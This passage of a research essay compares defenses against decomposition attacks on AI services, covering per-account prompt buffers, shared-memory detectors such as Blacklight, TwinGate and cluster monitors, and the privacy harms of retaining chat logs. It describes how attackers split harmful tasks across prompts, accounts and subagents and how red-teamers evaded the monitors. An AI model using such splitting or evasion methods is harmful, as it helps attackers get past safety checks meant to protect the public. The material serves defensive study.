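| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

Splitting questions had its clearest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost every question outright but answered 48.3% of the parts. This supports keeping a history for each account, because training a model to resist jailbreaks gives attackers more reason to split their questions, and checks on single requests are weakest against splitting.

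How much a history can protect depends on which models attackers already have. When Brown and colleagues replaced the weak model with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger model that anyone can download, it got 73% of the questions right both with and without help from GPT-5. Withholding GPT-5's answers would not have lowered that attacker's score. With Qwen2.5-72B, help from GPT-5 raised the score from 68% to 78%.

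All of these models are now old. GPT-5, the newest, dates from August 2025, and the Llama 3 models that Brown and colleagues used as detectors date from 2024. The weakness persisted in at least one later model. Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five innocent-looking questions and put them to GPT-5.2, which refused 1.8% of the questions outright and another 19.2% in part. They warn that partial refusals can still contain useful fragments, so a ledger would have to count some refusals toward a user's limit too.

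### Thirty prompts for each user

Brown and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could detect these attacks. They counted prompts as harmful if they came from splitting up the new questions, and as harmless if they came from splitting up original WMDP questions. The test is demanding because the "harmless" prompts also concern hazardous subjects. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

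On single prompts, Llama Guard 3, an earlier and smaller version of Meta's classifier, scored 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for split-up questions. The researchers then trained it on a fifth of the prompts the attacks had produced, an advantage a real provider might not have. The scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

The next step was to judge users instead of prompts. This assumes that the provider can trace every prompt to one account. The simplest method is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads as many of the user's most recent prompts as it can process at once. This worked well when, for example, every second prompt was harmful. But if someone asks three revealing questions and then 200 about cooking, a window of 30 prompts no longer contains any of the three.

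Brown and colleagues instead propose a buffer of the user's most suspicious prompts. One classifier scores each prompt as it arrives, and the buffer keeps the 30 with the highest scores, however old they are. A second classifier reads these from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service refuses the user's later requests. In the cooking example, the three revealing questions would stay in the buffer as long as they scored higher than most of the others.

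The method adds only one classifier call per request and a short list per user. The service could also delete every prompt that drops off the list, because a prompt that 30 others have outscored can never return. However, the remaining prompts would be the most compromising part of the user's history.

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With the specially trained Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, AUC was 0.76 for single prompts and 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it was 0.71 for single prompts and 0.86 for users. The larger model's advantage only on users suggests that recognizing a pattern across prompts depends more on general ability than scoring a single prompt does. Current models have much more general ability, so these results probably understate what a provider could now achieve with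 the same buffer.

The results look less impressive as a basis for blocking people. The next table shows the share of flags that were correct when Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases. The left column gives the share of an attacker's prompts that were harmful; the rest were harmless filler.

| Harmful share of prompts | Correct flags, single prompts | Correct flags, buffer |
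|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer works far better under heavy filler than a check on single prompts, which becomes useless. Even so, at least 81% of its flags were wrong in every row, and Brown and colleagues conclude that filler can still significantly increase false alarms for all the classifiers they tried. (They label the share of wrong flags "FPR", which normally means the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, but their numbers fit only the share of wrong flags.) The share of wrong flags also depends on how many of the simulated users were attackers, and it would be higher still on a real service, where attackers are presumably much rarer.

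A provider could hardly justify banning people automatically on this evidence, but it could use a flag to start a closer review, as OpenAI does with its account thresholds. A stricter setting would wrongly flag fewer people but miss more attackers.

The buffer also falls short of a cumulative limit because, like the companies' bans, it responds to what the user asked rather than to what the model answered. It relies on harmful prompts looking more suspicious, on average, than most harmless ones. A prompt asking for piece B of a set may never enter the buffer if it sounds like homework.

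### A separate budget for each analyst

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) is a working example of a database system that keeps a total for each analyst. It is designed for organizations in which several analysts query the same personal records under differential privacy. Earlier systems gave all the analysts one shared privacy budget, so an outside researcher who asked first could use it up and leave nothing for the company's own staff.

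DProvDB keeps what Zhang and He call a privacy provenance table. It has a row for each analyst and a column for each *view*, which is a summary of the data such as the number of employees by age, gender and education. Each cell records the total privacy loss so far from answering that analyst's queries with that view. An administrator sets a limit for each row, each column and the whole table. The row limit is a cumulative limit on one analyst's account. When an analyst sends a query, the system calculates what the totals would be if it answered. If they stay within all three limits, it answers and updates the cell; otherwise, it rejects the query.

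The charges do not always add up in the simple way. For each view, the system makes one noisy copy of the true figures, which no analyst sees, and gives each analyst a version with more noise added. A more accurate answer uses more of the budget. After each answer, the analyst's total for that view becomes

new total = the smaller of (loss of the hidden copy) and (old total + loss of the new answer)

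The following table uses an example from Zhang and He in which Alice and Bob query the same view. The last column shows the combined loss if the system drew fresh noise for every answer instead.

| Query | Alice's total | Bob's total | Combined loss, shared copy | Combined loss, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for an answer at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob asks for one at 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
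| Bob asks for one at 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Alice asks for one at 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Bob's second query needs more accuracy than the hidden copy has, so the system spends another 0.2 to improve the copy. The system charges Alice only 0.2 for her last query, because everything she has received comes from a copy with a loss of 0.7. Simple addition would have taken her to 1.1. A ledger of AI answers would need charges that depend on history in this way. If Bob's limit were 0.6, the system would reject his second query, and Alice could go on asking.

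Zhang and He also let the administrator set each analyst's limit according to a trust level from 1 to 10. In one version, if the highest level in use is 4, an analyst at level 1 gets a quarter of the budget of an analyst at level 4. An AI company could likewise set a higher limit for vetted researchers in a program like OpenAI's trusted access. The bookkeeping can be fast. On one of the test databases, DProvDB took about 3.5 milliseconds per query, after about 20 seconds spent preparing the views.

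The hidden copy also protects against collusion. If Alice and Bob pool their answers about this view, they learn no more than they would from the copy itself, so their combined loss is still 0.7. Losses from different views add up, but the limit on the whole table holds even if every analyst colludes.

That protection is hard to carry over to a chatbot. The company has no noisy copy that bounds what two users can learn by combining different pieces of a set. A single limit shared by all users would not help either, because ordinary chemistry questions from millions of unconnected users would soon exhaust it, and the service would have to refuse everyone.

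DProvDB's row limits are reliable partly because the organization knows who its analysts are. Zhang and He assume that laws or regulations forbid analysts to share their answers or budgets. Chatbot users have no such duty and may hold several accounts. Brown and colleagues argue that rotating accounts costs money and can look suspicious. They suggest that providers make throwaway accounts harder to get, for example through stricter checks on identity or payment.

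## The case for one memory shared by all users

The argument for a shared memory starts from how easily an attacker can get new accounts, though stricter checks at sign-up would make this harder. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) assume that an attacker controls many accounts (known as Sybil accounts in security research) and internet addresses, and switches to another when the service bans one. In an example with the per-account detector of Chen and colleagues, the attacker switched accounts after every ban and fooled the classifier after 328 queries. The detector caught six of those queries, and the classifier answered the other 322.

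Li and colleagues conclude that a defense should be "account oblivious", meaning it should compare each new query with everyone's recent queries and ignore who sent them.

A memory shared by all users needs a way to find near-copies without measuring the distance to every stored image. Li and colleagues tried the obvious approach, which is to treat all users as one account and run an existing detector on it. With a store of one million small images, Chen's detector added a delay about 240 times as long as the classification itself, and an older detector called PRADA added one 68 times as long. Both get slower as the store grows, and Li and colleagues point out that Facebook's moderation systems handle about 300 million images a day.

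### Fifty hashes for each image

Blacklight reduces each image to a short fingerprint that it can look up quickly. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) give the details in the paper's first version. For a small color picture, the method has five steps:

1. Blacklight rounds every pixel value to a coarse scale, in steps of 50. This *quantization* removes most of the tiny changes that an attacker makes between queries.
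2. It lays the rows of the picture end to end and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, so it yields 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. It combines each segment with a secret random value, called a salt, and computes a hash. The same segment always gives the same hash, but an attacker without the salt cannot compute it.
4. It sorts the hashes as numbers and keeps the top 50. These are the fingerprint.
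5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries. If more than 25 hashes match those of any one earlier query, it flags the new query as part of an attack.

Choosing the 50 hashes by sorting tends to pick the same ones from two near-copies. If one value changes enough to round differently, at most 20 of the 3,053 segments change, and the fingerprint loses about a third of one hash on average. Two pictures have to differ in roughly half of their segments before the overlap is likely to drop to 25 hashes, and unrelated pictures share very few. The salt keeps an attacker from predicting which segments will be in the fingerprint. The service changes the salt whenever it empties the store, for example once a day.

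Hashes are also fast to search. Blacklight looks up each of the 50 hashes in a table and finds the earlier query that turns up most often, so the search takes about as long in a large store as in a small one. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one larger image pixel by pixel with a million others, but a few milliseconds to check a fingerprint against 100,000 others. A fingerprint takes up about 1,600 bytes, so a million of them fit into 1.6 gigabytes, and a day of images at Facebook's volume would need about 480 gigabytes.

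The threshold of 25 matching hashes is a compromise between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. In the tests it kept the false alarm rate below 0.1%. On the small color pictures, lowering it to 15 caught more attacks that made larger changes to the image, but raised the false alarm rate to 0.74%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such defenses. A better feature extractor can improve the trade-off, but a designer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for a higher detection rate.

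### The comparison with the per-account defense

In the 2022 version of the paper, Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against eight attacks. Blacklight detected all of them, usually after two to nine queries, except for the Boundary Attack, which took just under 50 at worst. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying.

The 2020 version compares Blacklight with Chen's per-account detector on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that Chen and colleagues also used. Each attack could send up to 100,000 queries. Each cell gives the figure for Chen's detector first, then Blacklight's.

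| Attack | Attack queries flagged | Queries before the first flag | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% / 68.8% | 54 / 28 | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% / 99.6% | 53 / 2 | 78% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% / 96.4% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |

The zeros in the last column are evidence that Blacklight works, because without a defense the median attack needed only 760 to 6,447 queries. Zeros on some of the other image collections are weaker evidence. On handwritten digits, four of the five attacks failed more than half the time even with no defense, so Blacklight had less to prevent.

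The two detectors also differ in more than whether accounts share a store. Chen's detector needs 50 earlier images before it can judge anything, and it empties its store after each detection on the assumption that the ban will end the attack. Blacklight needs only one earlier near-copy and keeps its store. If Blacklight kept a separate store of fingerprints for each account, it would presumably still catch a second near-copy quickly, as long as it came from the same account. An attacker would then need a new account for nearly every query. For ECO, the quickest attack in the table, that means about 760 accounts, or $1,520 at the hypothetical price of $2 each. So a good part of Blacklight's advantage comes from needing less evidence, and sharing the store matters most where accounts cost almost nothing.

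### Why Blacklight does not ban anyone

Li and colleagues chose to reject flagged queries without acting against the account, after considering two other responses. Banning the account would lock out an honest user after a false alarm and do little to stop an attacker who has other accounts. Returning misleading answers would take extra computation and record-keeping, and the service would still have to avoid giving the attacker a correct answer by accident.

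If the service rejects only the flagged query, an honest user loses one answer. This only works if the service flags most of the attack, since the attacker learns from every query that gets through. At Chen's coverage of 1.8%, it would barely slow the attack.

A shared store adds another reason not to ban people, because a match may involve two people with no connection to each other. Someone who uploads a popular picture an hour after a stranger did would set off the alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about security cameras, whose stills are nearly identical for hours. The false alarm rate of 0.1% comes from standard collections of test images, and I expect a higher rate on a service where people pass the same pictures around.

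Rejections also reveal what other people have sent. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a test on Blacklight in which researchers sent 1,000 images to stand in for other users' queries, then resubmitted them mixed with 1,000 new ones. They used the rejections to guess which images were old, and every guess was right. Anyone with a copy of a picture could use the same test to find out whether someone else had recently submitted it. A separate store for each account avoids this leak but can't resist Sybil accounts. The paper treats this as a direct conflict between privacy and security.

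### Attacks that do not leave near-copies

Li and colleagues also extend Blacklight to text classifiers, but it still looks for very similar inputs. In other fields, attackers can vary what they send more widely.

Rashid and Such (2023) studied classifiers that detect malicious software. The attacker keeps altering a program until the classifier labels it harmless. Adding many unused features makes each version look different without breaking the program, which defeats a simple distance measure. But the attacker has to keep the features that do the damage. Their defense, *MalProtect*, therefore measures both how many features a new program shares with earlier ones and how far it is from them. It also checks whether the program has an unusual number of features and whether it fits the general pattern of legitimate queries. A trained model combines these scores into a decision.

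MalProtect keeps the latest 10,000 queries from all users in one history, because Rashid and Such expect attackers to hold several accounts. It reduced successful evasion by more than 80% on Android and Windows programs. When it detects an attack, it returns the label "malware", so the attempt looks to the attacker like an ordinary failure.

MalProtect succeeds by finding the part of an attack that cannot change. In a decomposition attack on a language model, that part is the purpose, which the user never has to state. To find it, one recent system groups similar activity and uses a language model to judge the suspicious groups, while another uses an encoder trained to recognize a shared purpose directly.

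### Clusters of suspicious sessions

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) starts from an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The attackers targeted about thirty organizations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used outside software to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic found the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Davis Brown also led the 2025 work that kept a buffer of suspicious prompts for each user, but the 2026 monitor does not assume that an attacker's requests come from one account.

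To test it, Brown and colleagues first built an attack of this kind. A supervising model is given the whole objective and hands out narrow tasks, each described as ordinary engineering, to agents that see nothing else. The supervisor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard hacking challenges alone and 37% with disguised help from GPT-5.2. An ordinary monitor that reads one agent's context at a time caught about 20% of these attacks, compared with nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation, at similar false alarm rates.

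As with the split-up biology questions, an attacker with a stronger model may gain nothing from the help. When GLM-5 was the supervisor, the attack solved 90% of the challenges with or without disguised help.

The defense handles each new request in four stages:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its context and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An encoder turns the context into an embedding, and the system compares this with the centers of existing clusters, which contain activity from all users. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
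3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious contexts, without duplicates.
4. If the request itself looks fairly suspicious, or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicious contexts from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the worst items on the list. It then allows or refuses the request.

The clusters save time because the system compares each request only with the cluster centers, which are far fewer than the past conversations. Regrouping all the conversations for every request would take time proportional to the square of their number. The system calls the language model in the last stage so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

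That model is instructed to treat similar steps across several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. This makes sense for detecting a distributed attack, but thirty students working on the same security exercise would produce the same pattern. Brown and colleagues warn in the instructions that their policy can block legitimate defensive work.

### What the shared clusters add

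Brown and colleagues simulated data center traffic by hiding 50 attacks among harmless conversations with coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, as the judge, so current models might well improve both sets of results. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests, which probably explains why the ordinary monitor does better here than its earlier 20%.

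| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Shared clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Shared clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The shared clusters also catch attacks about 30% earlier. In the heavier traffic, the paper's measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 attacker steps to 25.4. At that setting, the monitor with shared clusters caught 85% of attacks and refused something in 4.3% of harmless conversations. To catch as many attacks, the ordinary monitor had to refuse something in 9% of harmless conversations.

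Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table shows fewer attacks caught in heavier traffic, but it does not show the narrowing clearly because its rows for light and heavy traffic use different false alarm rates. The number of false alarms is also a concern. At a rate of 1.47%, about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations would include a refusal, which is more than the total of 272 harmful conversations. A real service presumably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

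Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs and exposed two weaknesses. Changes in vocabulary could spread one attack across several neighboring clusters, and ambiguous examples could remain in a cluster and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by making the monitor consider several related clusters at once and show the language model only the most suspicious items. They say an attacker who works hard at disguise can still complete part of a task.

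In the same exercise, people trying ordinary jailbreaks reused variations of the same trick when they switched user IDs, so the monitor unexpectedly became more likely to flag them as related activity built up across sessions. More activity within one conversation improved detection only at first. This is good evidence for sharing the memory, since a separate history for each account would have started empty after each switch.

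### Matching purposes in anonymous traffic

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does not use accounts, session IDs or internet addresses. Sun and colleagues assume that requests reach the service in one long stream, with an attacker's requests scattered among everyone else's. A homeowner and an arsonist might both ask about overloaded circuits and old wiring, so the system has to recognize when such questions fit together as parts of a harmful plan.

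TwinGate turns each request into two lists of numbers. The first, from an ordinary encoder, represents the request's literal meaning. The second comes from an encoder that Sun and colleagues trained to group requests by harmful purpose. They collected 8,681 harmful goals and used language models to split each one into innocent-looking pieces. For the goals used in training, the encoder learned to place the pieces of one goal close to each other and to a plain statement of the goal. It also learned to keep harmless requests away from these groups, but not to group the harmless requests together. When Sun and colleagues tried grouping those too, performance collapsed.

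If a new request's literal meaning nearly matches that of an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it finds the stored request with the most similar purpose and blocks the new one if the two purposes are similar enough. It saves both lists and the decision for later comparisons.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of the harmful goals it had not seen in training, and it blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. At the same detection rate, a monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests blocked nearly 100 times as many harmless requests. In one set of tests, TwinGate's first block came on average at position 2.65 in the attacker's sequence of requests, so the attacker already had one or two answers. Waiting for three matching requests instead of one would reduce mistaken links, but it cut detection from 77% to 51%.

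Sun and colleagues also ran live attacks with an automated agent. Its success rate fell from 99% without a defense to 9% with TwinGate, partly because its failed attempts stayed in the store and made later ones easier to recognize. The rate rose only to 18% when the attacker had a copy of the trained encoder and used it to avoid matches. Attempts to fill the store with misleading requests did not noticeably raise the false alarm rate.

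The rule about repeating earlier decisions is meant to keep common harmless questions from matching each other and looking like an attack, but it also applies a decision about one person's question to everyone who later asks nearly the same thing. If TwinGate wrongly blocks a popular question once, it may go on blocking it. If an attacker needs a piece of information that students often ask about, TwinGate will let the request through because it allowed the students' earlier ones. The main tests provide little evidence of how often either happens, because Sun and colleagues had removed repeated requests from the data.

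### Storage, speed and the cost of a mistake

Designers of a shared memory compress its records heavily because the system has to search everyone's records, rather than just one person's as with an account history.

| Design | What the service keeps | What it searches for each request | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-account image detector | 256 numbers for each image | One account's images | The service bans the account |
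| Per-user prompt buffer | 30 prompts for each user | One user's prompts | The service refuses the user's later requests |
| Blacklight | 50 hashes for each image | A table of everyone's hashes | The service refuses that query |
| TwinGate | Two lists of numbers and a decision for each request | Everyone's stored requests | The service refuses that request, and later near-copies |
| Shared clusters | Cluster centers and suspicious excerpts | All cluster centers, and occasionally the excerpts | The service refuses that request |

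TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, compared with about 200 for filters built on larger language models. It answered 99% of them within 300 milliseconds, and a service can hide this delay by running the check while the main model reads the prompt. A processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold the records of 6 million requests. At full speed, however, that many requests arrive in about an hour, after which the system has to merge or delete old entries. The prompt buffers kept for each user avoid this problem because their total size grows with the number of users rather than with traffic.

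Shared records can still harm users' privacy when names are left out. Blacklight's hashes are hard to turn back into pictures, but the cluster monitor keeps readable excerpts of conversations and shows them to a language model when evaluating another user's request. An account history, by contrast, is used only to evaluate requests from the person it came from.

Acting automatically on a match in a shared memory is easier to justify than acting on an account flag, because a mistaken match usually blocks one answer, while a mistaken flag can end all of a person's access. But with a shared memory, the service may refuse people because of what strangers asked. They cannot avoid this by behaving well, and the service can hardly explain the refusal without revealing something about the other requests.

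### A pattern without a person

Suppose a harmful task needs pieces A, B and C. One person might ask for all three through three accounts, or three strangers might ask for one piece each. The shared memory holds the same three requests in either case. If the system answers the request for C, a lone attacker gets all three pieces, but if it refuses, it may be turning away a stranger who has received nothing else. Sun and colleagues, who tested both TwinGate and a version of the clustering monitor, prove that no analysis of the requests alone can distinguish the two cases.

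None of these systems keeps a total for any individual user, so a shared memory cannot enforce a cumulative limit by itself. The systems can detect that a harmful project seems to be under way somewhere in the traffic and refuse the next step.

A service could combine the two kinds of memory. If requests from three accounts kept landing in the same suspicious clusters, it could add those accounts' totals together and apply one limit to the combined total. But classmates and colleagues also ask related questions, so the service would want other evidence, such as a shared payment card or closely matched timing, before counting answers given to one person against another's limit.

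## The case for keeping little or no history

A service that keeps a history for each account, or one memory for all its users, holds a record of what people ask. Some privacy scholars, judges and civil liberties groups regard such a record as a harm in itself. On this view, a service should judge only the current conversation, delete the text soon afterwards, and accept that it can't enforce a cumulative limit.

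Neil Richards, an American law professor, argues in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that people who know someone is watching what they read and think become less willing to explore "new, controversial, or deviant ideas". In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies store records of who contacted whom for six months to two years. Although the law did not cover the content of messages, the judges wrote that storing the records was likely to give people "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance". Privacy International, a campaign group, worried in 2007 that the US government could force Google to hand over its store of millions of people's searches.

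These objections apply even to a company with good intentions, because most of the documented harms came from events that the people who built the record had not planned.

### Twenty million searches under 650,000 numbers

In August 2006 AOL, then a large internet provider, published about 20 million searches that more than 650,000 of its users had made over three months. It intended the file for researchers and had replaced each user's name with a number. AOL took the file down within days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online.

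Two New York Times reporters soon identified the person behind one of the numbers, a 62-year-old woman in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people who shared her surname. Neither search identifies anyone by itself, but AOL had filed both under the same number, so the reporters could combine them and then see everything else she had looked up.

A ledger depends on the same kind of link between a user's records, and replacing the user's name with a code does not break it. AOL's file held about 31 searches per user, most of them a few words long. A few months of chatbot conversations can contain far more text, often with the user's job, family and health described in full sentences.

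Re-identification has also become much easier. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with professionals about their work, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and so to their authors. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous profiles to real identities. With 90% of their matches correct, they found up to 68% of the people they were looking for, while the best older method found almost none. Scientists who discuss their own papers are unusually easy to find, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary users. But a language model can repeat for thousands of people the work that took two reporters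 in the AOL case.

Removing names also leaves the sensitive content in place. OpenAI (2025) said in a court brief that its process for de-identifying chats does not aim to remove medical details, finances or confidential source code. The company's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classed only 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, but users were then sending about 18 billion messages a week, so that share comes to roughly 340 million.

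### A court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI wrote the brief because it was losing a legal dispute over its users' conversations. The New York Times had sued it in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and other publishers and authors brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted chat logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

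For four and a half months, a user who pressed "delete" could not rely on OpenAI's promise to erase the chat within 30 days. The general duty to preserve chats ended on September 26. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts.

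The parties then fought over how many of the logs the publishers could read. The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations involved their content, or about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, reasoning that the other chats bore on OpenAI's defense that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things.

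In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The court relied on the reduced number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the chats. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data.

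In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers were still awaiting a ruling on their copyright claims in November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). By then, courts had ordered the release of more than 100 million logs, mostly of people with no part in the dispute.

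The protective order makes this much less harmful than the AOL release. Experts under court supervision can't post the chats online, and none of these reports describes a leak from the sample. But a company can't promise users that a court will always add such protection. On December 5, 2026, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a California judge had ordered OpenAI to make one user's conversations public. OpenAI had argued that federal communications privacy law applied to the shooter's accounts. The judge disagreed and ordered most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

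That ruling also counts against keeping no history. Victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over what ChatGPT told the perpetrator, and they would have little chance of proving what it said without the logs.

Deleting records also carries legal risk. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), the news organizations suing OpenAI, accused it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations after the plaintiffs had requested them, partly in breach of the preservation order. They want the court to tell the jury about this. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that a company should settle on a short retention period before anyone sues, since deletions that begin or continue during a lawsuit can look like destruction of evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* argues that OpenAI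 might have avoided the privacy dispute if it had collected less data and kept it for less time.

A ledger would be an attractive target for such demands. The publishers had to take a sample because OpenAI compresses its old logs and must decompress them before it can search their text. A ledger has to be easy to search because the service would consult it before each answer. A prosecutor or a divorce lawyer could ask for one person's entry, already sorted by subject and hazard.

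### Contractors, thieves and later uses

Some of the people who read chats work for the company. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

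Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have since filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading people about this. OpenAI had already cited its terms of use in response to another privacy suit. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the terms "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties. That may be a good legal defense, but someone Cox interviewed who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor reading them.

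These contractors rate the quality of answers. A cumulative limit would bring in reviewers who look for misuse, and they would need to know whose account they were judging, or at least be able to restrict it. If the detectors were like the prompt buffer that Brown and colleagues tested in 2025, more than four in five flags would be wrong, and most of the people the reviewers read about would be innocent. Those people would have been flagged for their most alarming questions.

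Outsiders can also get into stored histories. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories, and DeepSeek secured it after Wiz got in touch. A blackmailer who copied a database like that would have to search through a lot of dull material, but a list of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts would make that search unnecessary.

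Companies also find new uses for data they already have, including data collected for safety. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. More than 140 million people had supplied the information, and in 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty to settle the US government's complaint. A list of the dangerous subjects someone has asked about is much more sensitive than a phone number, and an insurer, an employer or an immigration office might want it.

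*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the publishers in the copyright case claim OpenAI had assembled about 78 million de-identified conversations before the Times sued, and had used them internally to check for copyright infringement. Few users would object to that purpose, but it had nothing to do with why they had typed the messages, and the publishers could then demand the collection.

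### Whether people ask less

A record can also do harm even if nobody opens it, because it can make people afraid to ask questions. Researchers got a chance to measure this effect in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how widely the agency was collecting internet data.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months around the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Although the articles are legal to read, views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, depending on the comparison, and the trend changed from rising to falling.

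In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data on the popularity of 282 search terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, or to embarrass them in front of a friend. After June 2013, American searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent relative to the others. Outside the US, searches for personally sensitive terms also fell.

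Neither study could assign some people to be watched and others not, so a change in the news about terrorism might explain part of Penney's 30% drop. Marthews and Tucker compared many terms at once, which guards against this better, so I would put more weight on their smaller figure of a few percent.

The implications for chatbots are less clear. The 2013 revelations concerned a government spying in secret, while a cumulative limit would come from a company that announces it. A user who is told that only questions about pathogens count may feel freer to ask about divorce. ChatGPT's popularity doesn't settle the matter, because total use can grow while people leave out particular questions. The drop in 2013 wasn't in Google's total traffic either. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), written six months after the preservation order, put the company's weekly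 users at 800 million, and OpenAI now says more than a billion people use its models each week.

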